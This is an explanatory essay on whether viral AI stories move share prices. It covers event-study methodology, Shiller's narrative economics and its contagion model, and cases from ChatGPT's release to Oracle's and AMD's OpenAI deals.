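# Do viral stories about AI move markets, and do they threaten financial stability?

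## How share prices respond to news, and how an event study measures it

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, share and bond prices have repeatedly moved sharply within hours or days of an AI event such as a new model, a product launch, an essay or a public warning. Reporters and analysts usually name the event as the cause. If they are right, a widely repeated story can move a great deal of money. One worry is that such swings could spread from shares to banks and other lenders. Another is that they could steer money towards or away from AI research for poor reasons.

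On Monday 23 February 2026 the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, fell 1%. Based on the index's total value of $58.4 trillion two months earlier (Silverblatt, 2025, *Market Attributes*), that was a loss of nearly $600 billion. Many commentators blamed a fictional essay from the firm Citrini Research, about an AI-driven economic crisis in 2028, which had been spreading online. AP's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs and investors dump potential* (2026) attributed the fall to President Trump's weekend announcement of higher tariffs and to investors selling shares in companies that AI might hurt. The Financial Times, quoted in Fortune (2026) the next day, wrote that blog posts could now move shares, "or at least where people think that they do".

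To judge whether the essay caused the fall, we need to know how news affects a share price and to estimate what the price would have done without the news.

### A share price as discounted future profits

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. Investors would rather have a dollar today than a dollar in ten years, so they discount: for every year of waiting they divide the payment by 1 + r, where r is the yearly return they demand for holding something this risky. Suppose a company will pay its shareholders D dollars per share next year, and the payment will grow at a rate g every year after that. The share is then worth

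P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as g is smaller than r, the terms shrink and the endless sum comes to

P = D/(r − g).

If next year's payment is $1, r = 8% and g = 5%, the price is 1/0.03, or $33.33. If investors then lower their growth forecast to 4.5%, the price falls 14% to 1/0.035, or $28.57, even though next year's payment has not changed.

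The effect is large because the gap between r and g is small. The same half-point cut would have lowered the price by about 8% if the company had been growing at 2%, and by 25% if it had been growing at 6.5%. More of a fast-growing company's value also comes from payments far in the future: with r at 8%, payments after the tenth year make up about 75% of the price when growth is 5%, and about 56% when growth is 2%. Investors can soon check a forecast of next quarter's profits, but not one of profits in 2040.

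No company grows at a constant rate forever, and the formula is especially crude for a young AI firm that pays its shareholders nothing yet. A share in such a firm is more like a bet. Suppose it will be worth $100 if the firm's product succeeds and nothing if it fails. Investors who put the chance of success at 20% will pay $20. If they lower their estimate to 18%, they will pay $18, so a fall of two percentage points in the estimated chance cuts the price by a tenth. A large price move after modest news is therefore not, by itself, evidence of overreaction, meaning a move larger than the new information justifies.

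A story can also move a share price by changing r. If investors become nervous and demand a return of 8.5% instead of 8%, the share in the first example again falls from $33.33 to $28.57, even though profit forecasts have not changed. Investors cannot tell from the price alone whether profit forecasts or r changed.

New information here means facts relevant to a price that were not public before the event. If investors already make good use of public facts, the price already reflects them, and repeating them should not move it. Much of the dispute about AI stories is over whether real markets behave this way.

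### The event study, step by step

An event study is the standard way to measure how far prices around an event differ from what we would expect given the wider market's movements. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) is the textbook account.

The researcher first chooses the event date and the event window, the days over which to measure returns. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) recommends using the day investors first learn the news as the event date and keeping the window as short as possible. A common window is the day of the announcement and the day after, since some companies publish after the stock exchange closes.

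Next comes the estimation period, usually some months of trading before the window (MacKinlay mentions 120 days, and uses 250 in an example). It stops short of the event so that the event cannot distort the picture of normal behaviour. From these days the researcher fits the market model, a straight line that relates the share's daily return to the market's:

share's return = α + β × market's return + ε

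Here α is what the share tends to earn on a day when the market is flat, and β (beta) is how many per cent it tends to move when the market moves 1%. The last term, ε, is the part of the share's return that the line doesn't explain, and its standard deviation, σ, measures how much the return varies for reasons other than market moves.

The abnormal return on a day in the event window is the actual return minus the return that the line predicts. Adding up the abnormal returns over the window gives the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. To judge whether a CAR is large, the researcher divides it by the amount of noise to expect over that many days:

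t = CAR/(σ × √number of days)

If the event had no effect, t would fall outside the range from −1.96 to +1.96 only about 5% of the time.

In an invented example, a software share falls 6% on a day when the market falls 1%. Its beta is 1.2 and its α is roughly zero, so the model predicts a fall of 1.2%, and the abnormal return is −4.8%. The share's daily standard deviation is 2%, so t = −4.8/2 = −2.4. A move that large, up or down, would occur by chance on about 1.6% of days.

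MacKinlay illustrated the method with 600 quarterly earnings announcements made between 1989 and 1993 by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial index. He classed each as good, bad or neutral news by comparing the earnings with analysts' forecasts. On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was 0.97% for good news (t = 9.3), −0.68% for bad news (t = −6.9) and close to zero for neutral news. The good-news shares had also earned an abnormal return of about 1% over the previous twenty trading days, so investors had anticipated part of the news.

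### Where the method goes wrong

A t of −2.4 means that the share moved unusually that day, but it does not identify the cause. The most obvious problem is confounding news, meaning other price-moving news in the same window, such as the tariffs of February 2026. It can bias the estimate in either direction. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, studied share prices around the release of two Chinese AI models. Both windows included company earnings season, and one included renewed fighting between the US and Iran. These events may have added to the effect of a release or hidden some of it, so he declined to treat the price falls even as upper limits on the releases' effects.

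The market is an awkward benchmark for AI news because such news can move the market too. Seven technology companies made up 34.9% of the S&P 500's value at the end of 2025, according to Silverblatt. If a story about AI knocks 3% off those seven and leaves every other share alone, the index falls about 1%. The market model counts that 1% as a normal market movement and subtracts it from the effect that the researcher is trying to measure. In the invented example, the story may have caused some of the 1.2% that the model treated as normal.

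The difficulty is worse for a story about the whole economy, because the fall in the index is what needs explaining and there is no wider market to compare it with. About all one can do is compare the day with an average day. CFA Institute's *Fact File* (2012) put the index's average daily return between 1950 and mid-2012 at 0.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.98%. Against that history, a fall of 1% has a t-statistic of about −1, so an event study of the index alone could not distinguish the fall on 23 February 2026 from an ordinary fall.

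The choice of window can change the result of an event study. If the window in the invented example is five days instead of one, and the share moves normally on the other four, the CAR is still −4.8%, but the noise grows from 2% to about 4.5% and t shrinks from −2.4 to −1.1. A window that is too short can miss the price reaction. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated, so a two-day window around the release would have missed nearly all of the movement. Taboga concedes that the exact boundaries he chose are "somewhat arbitrary". A researcher who tries several windows and reports only the most striking result will find effects where there are none.

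Event studies are reliable mainly because they average over many events, but the famous AI episodes are mostly single events. MacKinlay calculated how often the test would detect a true effect of 2% in shares with a 2% standard deviation. It would do so 17% of the time with one share and 99% of the time with twenty separate cases. He thought tests on a single event "not likely to be useful". Failing to find an effect in one episode is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

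If shares in twenty software companies fall after one essay, the falls count as twenty separate pieces of evidence only if the shares moved independently, and on a day of bad news for software they did not. Suppose their average abnormal return is −1.5% and each has a standard deviation of 2%. If the shares are independent, the standard error of the average is 0.45% and t is −3.4. If any two of them have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 1.16% and t is −1.3, so the twenty shares carry about as much evidence as three independent ones. MacKinlay's remedy is to treat the group as one portfolio and judge its return against the portfolio's own past variation.

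The way events enter the sample can also bias an event study. Most people hear of an AI story's effect on the market because the market moved. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, showed how such selection can distort estimates. They simulated markets of 500 firms in which an event raised the shares of about 50 firms by 3% on one day. The market and a size factor (the gap between the returns of small and large companies) drove all the shares. They then estimated abnormal returns using the market alone, as a researcher unaware of the size factor might. When event days fell at random, the errors averaged out to less than 0.1 percentage points. When events were more likely on days with a high size factor, the estimate was 2.7 points too high, so a 3% effect looked like nearly 6%.

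Their selection rule favoured the most extreme days, so the 2.7-point error should not be taken as typical. But anyone who lists AI events by looking for days of big moves is using the same kind of rule. Comparing the affected firms with the unaffected ones removed the error in that simulation, because the size factor had lifted both groups equally. This relied on the affected firms being chosen at random. When firms with less exposure to the size factor were more likely to be affected, the comparison was off by half a point, still a much smaller error than the market model's.

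Turbulent days make these problems worse, because any error in a share's estimated beta is multiplied by the market's move. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu re-examined a well-known result about 21 November 2008, when news leaked that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury Secretary. Banks with connections to Geithner appeared to gain 2 to 3% relative to other financial firms. But the connected banks had an average beta of 1.43, against 0.83 for the others, and on the next trading day the market rose 6.5%. The difference in beta alone would have put the connected banks about 3.9 points ahead that day. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu instead compared the connected banks with a basket built from all listed shares, weighted so that its past returns matched those of the banks (a technique called synthetic control), the effect shrank to almost nothing.

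The simple version of an event study agrees with the sophisticated one when the windows are short and there are many events at more or less random times. Most of the AI episodes meet only the first condition, a short window.

### How often shares fall 1% anyway

The S&P 500 falls by 1% or more on about one trading day in ten, which is useful to know before looking for the cause of any one fall. The average year since 1950 has had about 25 such falls in roughly 250 trading days, according to *S&P 500 Sees Another 1% Drop* (Hawkridge, 2025). Silverblatt counted 19 in 2024 and 29 in 2025, both strong years for shares.

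Counting both rises and falls, the S&P 500 has moved at least 1% on about 26% of days in an average year since April 1987, according to Nasdaq Dorsey Wright's *SPX Volatility Study* (2026). By mid-June 2026 the figure for the year was 24%, so the first half of 2026 was, if anything, slightly calmer than average, despite talk of an AI bubble. From 1997 to 2003, the years around the dot-com boom and bust, the annual figure never dropped below 30%.

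These averages hide wide variation. Fisher Investments' *By the Numbers* (2026) counted three days with moves above 1% in 1964, and more than 160 in each year from 1931 to 1933. Large moves also cluster. Of the 56 that Nasdaq Dorsey Wright's *SPX Volatility Study Update* (2026) counted in 2025, 23 came in March and April, when tariffs dominated the news. One in ten is therefore too high a base rate for a quiet month and far too low for a volatile one, so the surrounding weeks make a fairer comparison than the long-run average. The fall of 23 February 2026 was the fourth of at least 1% in the year's first 35 trading days, or about one day in nine.

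AI news is so frequent that some stories will coincide with market falls by chance. Suppose 36 AI stories a year are big enough for a reporter to mention in a market summary. Even if none of them had any effect, three or four would land on a day when the index fell 1% or more. Counting the following day as well raises the number to about seven, which could easily create the impression that AI stories sink markets.

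### Five questions to ask of each case

No single test can separate a story's effect from coincidence, but combining several partial tests can help. The same five questions apply to every episode, from ChatGPT to the sell-off of late 2026.

1. *Was there new information?* Here one compares the publication with what was already public. A laboratory that announces a cheaper model has released facts. A fictional scenario contains none, though it may lead readers to notice consequences of old facts that they had not worked out. Some investors would count a good new argument as information too. Counting only facts has the advantage that one can check the answer.

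2. *When did prices move, relative to publication and to the story's spread?* A cause has to come before its effect, and a story has two relevant times, since most investors may hear of it days after it appears. Hours matter as well. On 23 February 2026, as Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, recorded at midday, the index opened about flat and rose briefly before it fell. An explanation of that day has to fit the pause.

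3. *Did the assets named by the story move most?* If a story is about software companies losing their customers, then software shares should fall further than, for instance, supermarkets. This is often the best evidence that a single day can supply, because tariffs or a war would usually produce a different ranking of losers. The comparison should use abnormal returns. High-beta shares fall furthest in almost any sell-off, and many AI shares have high betas.

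4. *What else happened?* It is not enough to list the other news. One has to ask what pattern of gains and losses each rival cause would have produced, and whether the actual pattern looks more like one than another. Sometimes two causes predict the same losers, and then the data cannot divide the blame between them.

5. *Did the move last?* If the news was real, the price should stay near its new level. A quick reversal points to overreaction. Unfortunately the evidence decays fast. A share with a daily standard deviation of 2% will drift by about 9% in either direction over twenty trading days for reasons of its own, which is nearly twice the 4.8% fall in the invented example, so a recovery a month later proves very little about a single company. A fall that lasts is ambiguous too: investors may have learned something true, or they may simply have gone on believing the story.

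## Narrative economics: the claim that popular stories drive markets

The best-known argument that stories can move an economy, whether or not they are true, comes from the Yale economist and Nobel laureate Robert Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association. Shiller defines a narrative as a simple story or easily expressed explanation of events that many people want to repeat because it stirs emotions or seems to serve their interests. When a gloomy narrative spreads, people put off buying furniture, hiring staff or starting a business, and if enough people do so at once, they can cause or deepen a slump. He applied the idea to the recession of 1920–21, the Great Depression and the recession of 2007–09. His 2019 book of the same title expands the address and extends the argument to financial panics.

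A much weaker claim is that popular stories only describe price moves that have already happened. Shares fall, reporters look for a reason, and their explanation becomes popular because of the fall. Stories and prices would move together on either view, so a chart showing that they do is not enough to tell which is right. Without the story, prices would have moved anyway on the weaker view, but less or not at all if Shiller is right. A real event may also start a price move that the story then makes bigger. Shiller leans towards the strong version. He thinks new narratives can often count as causes in their own right, since each begins in the mind of one person or a few.

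### How a story spreads

Shiller borrowed a model that Kermack and McKendrick devised in 1927 for infectious diseases. It sorts the population into three groups. S is the fraction who are susceptible, meaning that they have not yet caught the story. I is the fraction who are infected: they believe the story and pass it on. R is the fraction who have recovered, in the sense that they have lost interest and no longer spread it. The groups change over time as follows:

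dS/dt = −cSI

dI/dt = cSI − fI

dR/dt = fI

The contagion rate c is the number of people one carrier would win over per day if the story were new to everyone. Only a fraction S of the people a carrier meets are still susceptible, so all carriers together win over cSI new people per day. Carriers lose interest at the forgetting rate f, so the average carrier repeats the story for 1/f days.

The number of carriers grows as long as cS exceeds f. At the start S is close to 1, so a story takes off only if c/f is greater than 1. This ratio is the reproduction number, the number of people an early carrier wins over before losing interest. Once S drops below f/c, the story starts to fade, even though nothing about it has changed.

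The model also gives the story's final reach. Dividing the first equation by the third gives dS/dR = −(c/f)S. If almost everybody starts out susceptible, it follows that S = e^(−(c/f)R). At the end no carriers remain, so S = 1 − R, and the fraction z of people whom the story eventually reaches satisfies

1 − z = e^(−(c/f)z)

A story with a contagion rate of 0.5 a day and a forgetting rate of 0.4 has a reproduction number of 1.25. The equation then gives z = 0.37, so the story reaches about 37% of people, and only about 2% are repeating it at its peak. If the forgetting rate is 0.1 instead, the reproduction number is 5, the story reaches over 99% of people, and nearly half are repeating it at the peak. The two stories are equally contagious in any one conversation, but the second spreads further because people repeat it for ten days instead of two and a half.

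Small differences matter a lot near the threshold. If the contagion rate of the first story were 0.4 instead of 0.5, hardly anybody would hear it, whereas a reproduction number of about 1.4 is enough to reach half the population. A slight change in either rate can start an epidemic, and the public notices only long after the change, so Shiller expects the causes of a story's success to be hard to find. The equations do not account for whether a story is true, so its reach is no evidence that it is correct.

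If both rates double, the story reaches the same number of people in half the time, so the same model can describe a craze lasting days or one lasting decades. Shiller's main example, the Laffer Curve, is a slow one. This diagram, which shows that tax revenue can fall if tax rates rise too far, became famous after the journalist Jude Wanniski wrote in 1978 that the economist Arthur Laffer had drawn it on a restaurant napkin four years earlier. Newspaper mentions peaked in 1981 and then declined for many years. Adam Smith had already warned that taxes could discourage work, and US Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon had argued for tax cuts on similar grounds in the 1920s. Wanniski added the napkin story, though Laffer later said he could not remember the dinner.

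A rise and fall in mentions shows how talk spreads, but the model's equations contain no prices. Linking talk to share prices requires an assumption about how long people act on a story. If everyone who catches it buys shares and keeps them, the price rises and stays up, but if they sell when they lose interest, the price rises and falls with the number of carriers. Shiller relays a warning that people may stop repeating an idea and still act on it. Some researchers have fitted the model to social media posts about DeepSeek's R1, but even a close fit is compatible with a lasting price change, a temporary one or none.

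### Share prices and old news

The most direct way to test whether stories move prices is to look for stories that contain no new information. The most famous case is EntreMed, a small biotechnology company. On a Sunday in May 1998, The New York Times ran an article about its work on possible cancer drugs. The journal *Nature* and several newspapers, including the Times itself, had reported the same research more than five months earlier. EntreMed's shares had closed at about $12 on Friday. They opened at $85 on Monday, closed near $52, and closed above $30 in each of the following three weeks. Other biotechnology shares rose too.

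This is stronger evidence than most single cases provide. The stock exchange was closed on the Sunday, so Monday's jump cannot have prompted the article, and a fourfold rise in a day is far larger than ordinary daily price changes. The article's prominence was arguably information in itself, because it suggested that well-informed people were now taking the drugs more seriously. That might justify some rise, but hardly the opening price of $85, since anyone who paid it had lost about 39% by the close. Three weeks later, the shares were still worth more than twice their price before the article, so a lasting price change does not prove that there was real news.

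EntreMed was an extreme case. Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, studied how investors usually treat old company news. He measured a story's staleness by how closely its wording matched the previous ten stories about the same firm. Share prices reacted less to stale stories than to fresh ones, so investors partly recognise repeats. But when a share price moved on a day of stale news, it tended to move back over the following week. Individual investors traded more aggressively on stale news, and the reversals were larger in the shares they traded most. A repeated story therefore usually seems to cause a modest price move that partly reverses within days.

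Something similar may happen to whole markets. Birz (2017), in *Stale Economic News, Media and the Stock Market*, classified newspaper headlines about US unemployment figures and found that they predicted the S&P 500's return in the following week, even though investors can read the official release before newspapers cover it. The effect reversed completely in the week after that.

On the Bloomberg terminal, a news and data service that many professional traders use, articles that combine material from several earlier ones move share prices more than reprints do, and the moves are more likely to reverse over the next week. The immediate reaction to old news has weakened over time, but the gap between combined articles and reprints has widened. An essay that arranges familiar facts about AI into a new and frightening order may have a similar effect.

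### What newspapers blame for the largest moves

*What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) starts with price moves. It lists the 1,179 days between 1900 and 2023 on which the US stock market rose or fell by at least 2.5%. Trained readers recorded how the next day's newspapers explained each jump. The newspapers attributed over 36% of the jumps to government policy, including interest-rate decisions, 23.5% to news about the economy and 11.2% to news about companies. They gave no identifiable reason for 17%. The unexplained share has fallen from about 35% to about 10% over the past 90 years.

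If viral stories with no event behind them often caused crashes, one might expect more unexplained jumps than this. Reporters may prefer a respectable cause to an embarrassing one, but Baker and colleagues found signs that the explanations had some basis. Jumps that newspapers attributed to monetary policy were much more common on the day of a Federal Reserve meeting or the day after. When an explanation implied that certain industries should move most, those industries also tended to do so.

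Still, the results do not rule out a role for stories. An interest-rate decision may start a fall while a popular story determines whether the fall is 1% or 4%. Baker and colleagues did not examine whether the size of the jumps matched the news. The newspapers also sometimes disagree about the cause of a jump. When US shares rose by about 5% on 26 December 2018, The Wall Street Journal reported that investors were baffled, The New York Times credited strong holiday shopping, and the Los Angeles Times offered three explanations.

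Newspapers also explain smaller moves less often. Between 1945 and 2019 they gave no reason for 9.6% of moves above 2.5%, but for 17.2% of moves between 2% and 2.5%. In a small random sample of days without a jump, the figure was 43%. Most of the market-wide moves that people attribute to AI stories, including the 1% fall of 23 February 2026, are below 2.5%, where even a journalist writing the next morning has much less evidence of the cause.

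### Stories and hiring

Shiller's thesis covers share prices as well as booms and slumps, and the most ambitious test of the claim about booms and slumps uses the 10-K, the yearly report in which managers of listed US companies explain their results. In *The Macroeconomics of Narratives*, Flynn and Sastry (2024) counted positive and negative words in these reports for 1995 to 2018, with 100,936 observations of one firm in one year. They called a firm optimistic if its balance of positive over negative words was above the median for the whole sample. Employment grew about 3.6 percentage points more at optimistic firms than at pessimistic ones, after allowing for lasting differences between firms and for conditions in each industry that year.

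Flynn and Sastry tested whether managers sound optimistic because they know something good about their firm, which would make the hiring sensible. Optimistic firms went on to have lower profitability and lower share returns, and their managers' sales forecasts turned out too high. Flynn and Sastry also looked at firms whose chief executive had left because of death, illness, personal reasons or voluntary retirement, which should have little to do with the firm's prospects. Where a change of chief executive altered the tone of the report, hiring changed by a similar amount.

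They also found signs of contagion. A firm was more likely to be optimistic if more of the other firms had been optimistic the year before, even after allowing for how the economy went on to perform. When they put these estimates into a standard business-cycle model, swings in optimism accounted for 32% of the fall in output in the early 2000s recession, 18% of the fall in the Great Recession and 19% of the overall variance of output.

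The hiring result is much more certain than the last three numbers, which depend on the model, especially on how much one firm's expansion encourages others to expand. Evidence also conflicts on whether optimism is mistaken. *Do Mood Swings Drive Business Cycles and Is It Rational?* attributes more than half of the fluctuations in hours worked and output to mood swings, but reports that productivity rises eight to ten quarters after a bout of optimism, so the optimists may have been partly right. Both findings could be true, because tests on individual firms can show that the most optimistic firms were wrong to be more optimistic than their peers without showing whether the optimism they all shared was justified.

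### Objections and replies

Many economists doubt that researchers are measuring narratives at all. Roos and Reccius (2022), in *Narratives in economics*, reviewed papers with "narrative" in their titles and found that only some treated stories as causes, while many that claimed to measure stories had measured topics. One article might argue that AI will destroy software companies and another that it won't. The two have the same topic and nearly the same vocabulary, but they should push share prices in opposite directions. Roos and Reccius also challenged one of Shiller's examples, the claim that talk of "sustainability" leads people to spend less. They replied that the popular version of the idea in the US calls for more investment in green technology.

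Taibi and Osterrieder (2026), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Systematic Literature Reviews*, found that studies of financial narratives still often reduce them to topics or to a positive or negative tone, as the main measure in Flynn and Sastry does. *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (2025) proposes a stricter definition, under which a narrative has to link two separate events as cause and effect, so an optimistic tone alone doesn't make an annual report a narrative. Flynn and Sastry also built measures of more specific narratives, and the IMF's *How Animal Spirits Affect the Economy* (2025) lists excitement about AI among those that researchers have extracted from company documents. This measurement problem is less serious for a single viral essay, because anyone can read the text and look up when it appeared.

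Prices may also drive stories. Shiller concedes that economists cannot easily rule this out, and that he knows of no controlled experiment showing that narratives cause economic fluctuations. Stories and prices may well influence each other at the same time. In *Exploring Narrative Economics*, Lomas and Cliff (2021) built a simulated market in which traders' opinions move prices and prices change opinions. The simulation shows that this loop is possible, but not how strong it is in real markets.

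The best replies use stories that prices could not have caused, such as the Sunday article about EntreMed and the deaths and illnesses of chief executives. Shiller describes another example from a survey of institutional investors and wealthy Americans that he has run since 1989. Respondents gave a higher probability of a stock market crash if there had been an earthquake within 30 miles of them in the previous 30 days. Share prices don't cause earthquakes, so the fear must have come from the event or from talk about it. But the survey answers don't show whether respondents also sold shares.

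Macaulay and Song (2022), in *Narrative-Driven Fluctuations in Sentiment*, compared news reports about the inversion of the US yield curve, which happens when short-term government bonds pay more than long-term ones. Some reports treated the inversion as a sign of a coming recession, and exposure to those reports was associated with more pessimistic posts on Twitter. The comparison is useful because the event was the same for everyone, but pessimistic people may choose pessimistic newspapers.

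The strongest objection to the famous examples is that people pick them afterwards. Thousands of stories circulate at any time, most of them fail, and nobody checks whether prices moved after those. Shiller admits that he chose the Laffer Curve from a vast number of narratives partly because its name is easy to search for. He also compares stories to films, whose success the industry cannot predict. In a 2019 lecture at the LSE, he added that a story's contagion rate depends on which other stories are circulating, which is plausible but makes the rate even harder to estimate in advance. A theory that can identify a contagious story only once it has spread can explain almost any boom. The best-known AI episodes have the same selection problem.

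To avoid this, researchers can study every case instead of only the memorable ones, as Tetlock did with company news and Flynn and Sastry did with annual reports. They can also test whether stories improve a forecast. Gueta, Feder and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Learn Macroeconomic Narratives from Social Media?*, collected 2.4 million Twitter posts from 2007 to 2020 and a smaller set from 2021 to 2023. In one test, the language model GPT-3.5 summarised a month of posts, and a second model used the summaries and past prices to predict whether the S&P 500 would rise or fall. The second model was right about 63% of the time, against about 60% with prices alone and 58% for always guessing a rise. The gain from adding the posts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). In another test, which forecast a measure of expected market volatility a week ahead, adding posts reduced the errors slightly,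 but adding random words reduced them slightly more.

Gueta and colleagues regard this as a negative result, and it is evidence against the idea that social media posts can predict the market. It is weaker evidence against Shiller's claim that popular stories drive markets. The S&P 500 test had only about 90 cases, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and the test would probably have missed a real improvement of three points. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models. More importantly, if investors react to a story within hours, yesterday's posts will not help predict tomorrow's prices, even if they moved yesterday's.

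## Rallies on AI news: ChatGPT, OpenAI's suppliers and companies that rename themselves

If popular stories can lower share prices, they should be able to raise them too. Rallies on AI news have been at least as large as the falls, although people rarely ask why prices rose. Some rallies followed a signed contract or a product that anyone could try, and at least one followed little more than a company changing its name.

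### ChatGPT and the firms whose work it could do

In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) asked whether the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 raised the value of firms whose employees do work that such a system can speed up. To score each firm, they first had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo model rate the 19,265 tasks that O*NET, a US government database, lists for 923 occupations. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on top of ChatGPT, and 0 otherwise. About 14% of tasks scored 1, including adjusting a telemarketer's sales script, and another 22% scored 0.5. Research assistants who rated a sample of the tasks by hand largely agreed with the model's ratings.

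An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, and a firm's exposure is the average across its occupations, weighted by how many staff work in each. If 60% of a firm's staff have jobs that score 0.5 and 40% have jobs that score 0.1, the firm scores 0.34, which is close to the average for the 2,518 listed firms in the study. Among the 100 largest US firms, IBM scored highest, while Starbucks, Walmart and UPS were near the bottom.

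Eisfeldt and colleagues sorted the firms into five groups by exposure and compared the returns of the top and bottom groups from 30 November to 14 December, when Twitter users were discussing ChatGPT heavily. After adjusting for the market, the top group beat the bottom group by 0.44 percentage points a day (t = 4.7), or nearly 5% over the eleven trading days. For a share with r = 8% and g = 5%, raising the growth forecast by only about 0.14 percentage points produces a 5% gain, so the move was not obviously too big for the news.

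Investors bid up firms whose workers AI might replace. If software can do part of a proofreader's job, the employer may save on wages, and the savings go to shareholders.

The gap was just as large when Eisfeldt and colleagues left out the information and professional-services sectors, and it was similar when they compared firms within the same industry. It therefore probably doesn't just reflect technology companies in the top group rising because they sell AI. The researchers also controlled for four measures of how much a firm's products stand to gain from AI. With those controls, a firm one standard deviation more exposed than another had a cumulative abnormal return about 1.4 percentage points higher, compared with 1.7 points without them.

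The study is good evidence that investors revalued exposed firms relative to other firms in those two weeks, but it is less clear that ChatGPT caused all of the change. On the day of the release Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, signalled smaller interest-rate rises, and the S&P 500 rose about 3%. If the estimated difference between the two groups' betas was off by 0.2, that rise would have created a gap of 0.6 percentage points that day alone. Eisfeldt and colleagues also adjusted for how shares of different size, price level, profitability and investment were performing, and the daily gap shrank from 0.44 to 0.35 points. So perhaps a fifth of the original effect came from broader shifts in the market. They found no significant gap just before or just after the window, so a long-running trend is unlikely to explain the result. Because they compared firms with one another, they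 could not tell whether ChatGPT raised or lowered the market as a whole.

It is also hard to say what the new information was. Developers could already pay to use similar OpenAI models, but nobody knew how easily ordinary people would take to one. A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days. Investors may have reacted to the system's abilities, the number of users or the talk about it, and the three arrived together.

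The gap had not closed three months later, and had even widened in early March 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. Over the following months, analysts raised their profit forecasts more for exposed firms, and those firms' actual profits improved more too. Investors therefore seem to have been right about the direction, at least at first.

But their ranking of winners may not have lasted. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured exposure by how closely a firm's share price moved with actual use of AI models between January 2024 and April 2026. Firms exposed by this measure also did better around later releases from the leading laboratories. However, Borri and colleagues also converted their results into scores for occupations, and earlier scores built from task lists explained less than 2% of the differences in these new scores.

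### Oracle and AMD: large orders from one customer

Oracle, a software and cloud company, published its quarterly results on the evening of 9 September 2025. Profit and revenue were slightly below analysts' forecasts, but its backlog, the contracted revenue it had yet to earn, had grown 359% in a year to $455 billion. Oracle forecast that yearly revenue from its cloud infrastructure business would rise from $18 billion to $144 billion within five years. The next day the shares rose almost 36%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oracle's stock makes biggest single-day gain in 26 years* (2025), and closed at $328.33, still their record close. Much of the expected revenue was to come from OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Oracle shares soar on AI contracts* (2025).

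Oracle had clearly released new information, the price moved afterwards, and no other news could plausibly lift one large company by a third in a day. It is less clear whether 36% was the right amount. The jump added more than $200 billion to Oracle's market value, while the backlog had grown by about $356 billion in a year. The backlog is future revenue, much of which Oracle has to spend on chips, buildings and electricity. For the new contracts alone to justify the jump, Oracle would have had to keep more than half of that revenue as profit. Investors must have expected more contracts to follow, as Oracle's chief executive had said they would. One analyst told SiliconANGLE that the market was responding to Oracle's confidence as much as to its results.

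More contracts followed, but Oracle's share price fell anyway. Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle Stock Is Now Down Almost 70% From its Peak*, put the backlog at $664 billion in November 2026. The shares closed at just over $241 the day before the jump and ended 2025 at $194.91, so they lost the whole gain within four months. On 20 November 2026 they closed at $101.19, 58% below the price before the announcement. The S&P 500 was slightly up for the year at that point, so a weak market does not explain the decline.

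The reversal suggests overreaction but does not prove it. A share with a daily standard deviation of 3% typically moves about 26% up or down over the 78 trading days from the jump to the end of 2025, and Oracle fell 41%. Investors also learned more over that period about what the contracts would cost. In its latest quarter, Oracle's capital expenditure was $28.5 billion, which exceeded the cash coming in from its business by $5.4 billion, so its free cash flow was negative. Ehsan thinks investors doubt whether much of the backlog will ever become free cash flow.

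Shares in AMD, a chip designer, made a similar jump a month after Oracle's. On 6 October 2025 AMD announced that OpenAI would install AMD processors drawing a total of 6 gigawatts over several years, an order that could bring in tens of billions of dollars. The shares started at $164.67, rose as much as 37.7% during the day and closed up 23.7% at $203.71, according to Sun (2025), in *AMD Stock Soars Almost 24% on Deal with OpenAI*. Anyone who bought at the day's high had lost about 10% by the close.

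A year later none of AMD's jump had reversed. The shares traded at about $621 in early October 2026, three times their closing price on the day of the deal, according to a price listing beside FinancialContent's *Why Oracle (ORCL) Shares Are Trading Lower Today* (2026). This doesn't prove that the investors who bought on 6 October 2025 were right, because other chip shares had also soared and AMD had signed a similar deal with Meta. But Oracle and AMD both leapt after announcing a huge order from OpenAI, and only Oracle's gain reversed, so investors' enthusiasm for OpenAI's orders was not reliably a mistake.

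### Circular financing

In return for the order, AMD granted OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covered up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the right in stages, which depend on how much computing power it buys, targets for AMD's share price and milestones that OpenAI must reach. One stage requires the shares to reach $600 (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). At that price all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, perhaps as much as OpenAI will pay AMD for the processors.

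This is a form of circular financing, in which a supplier funds its customer's purchases. Suppose a chipmaker sells an AI company $10 billion of chips and gives it $4 billion of shares. The announced order is $10 billion, but the customer's net cost is only $6 billion. The customer has shown that it wants the chips at a 40% discount, which is weaker evidence of demand than paying full price. Green (2025) made a similar argument in *AMD Pays a High Price for Blockbuster OpenAI Deal*, saying that AMD was paying heavily to take part in the AI boom.

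When AMD's shares rose by $39 on the day of the announcement, the shares that OpenAI stood to receive became worth about $6 billion more. OpenAI could later sell them, or borrow against them, to help pay for the chips, so investors' excitement about the order helps to some extent to fund it. This makes the deal more likely to go ahead if AMD's share price rises than if it falls.

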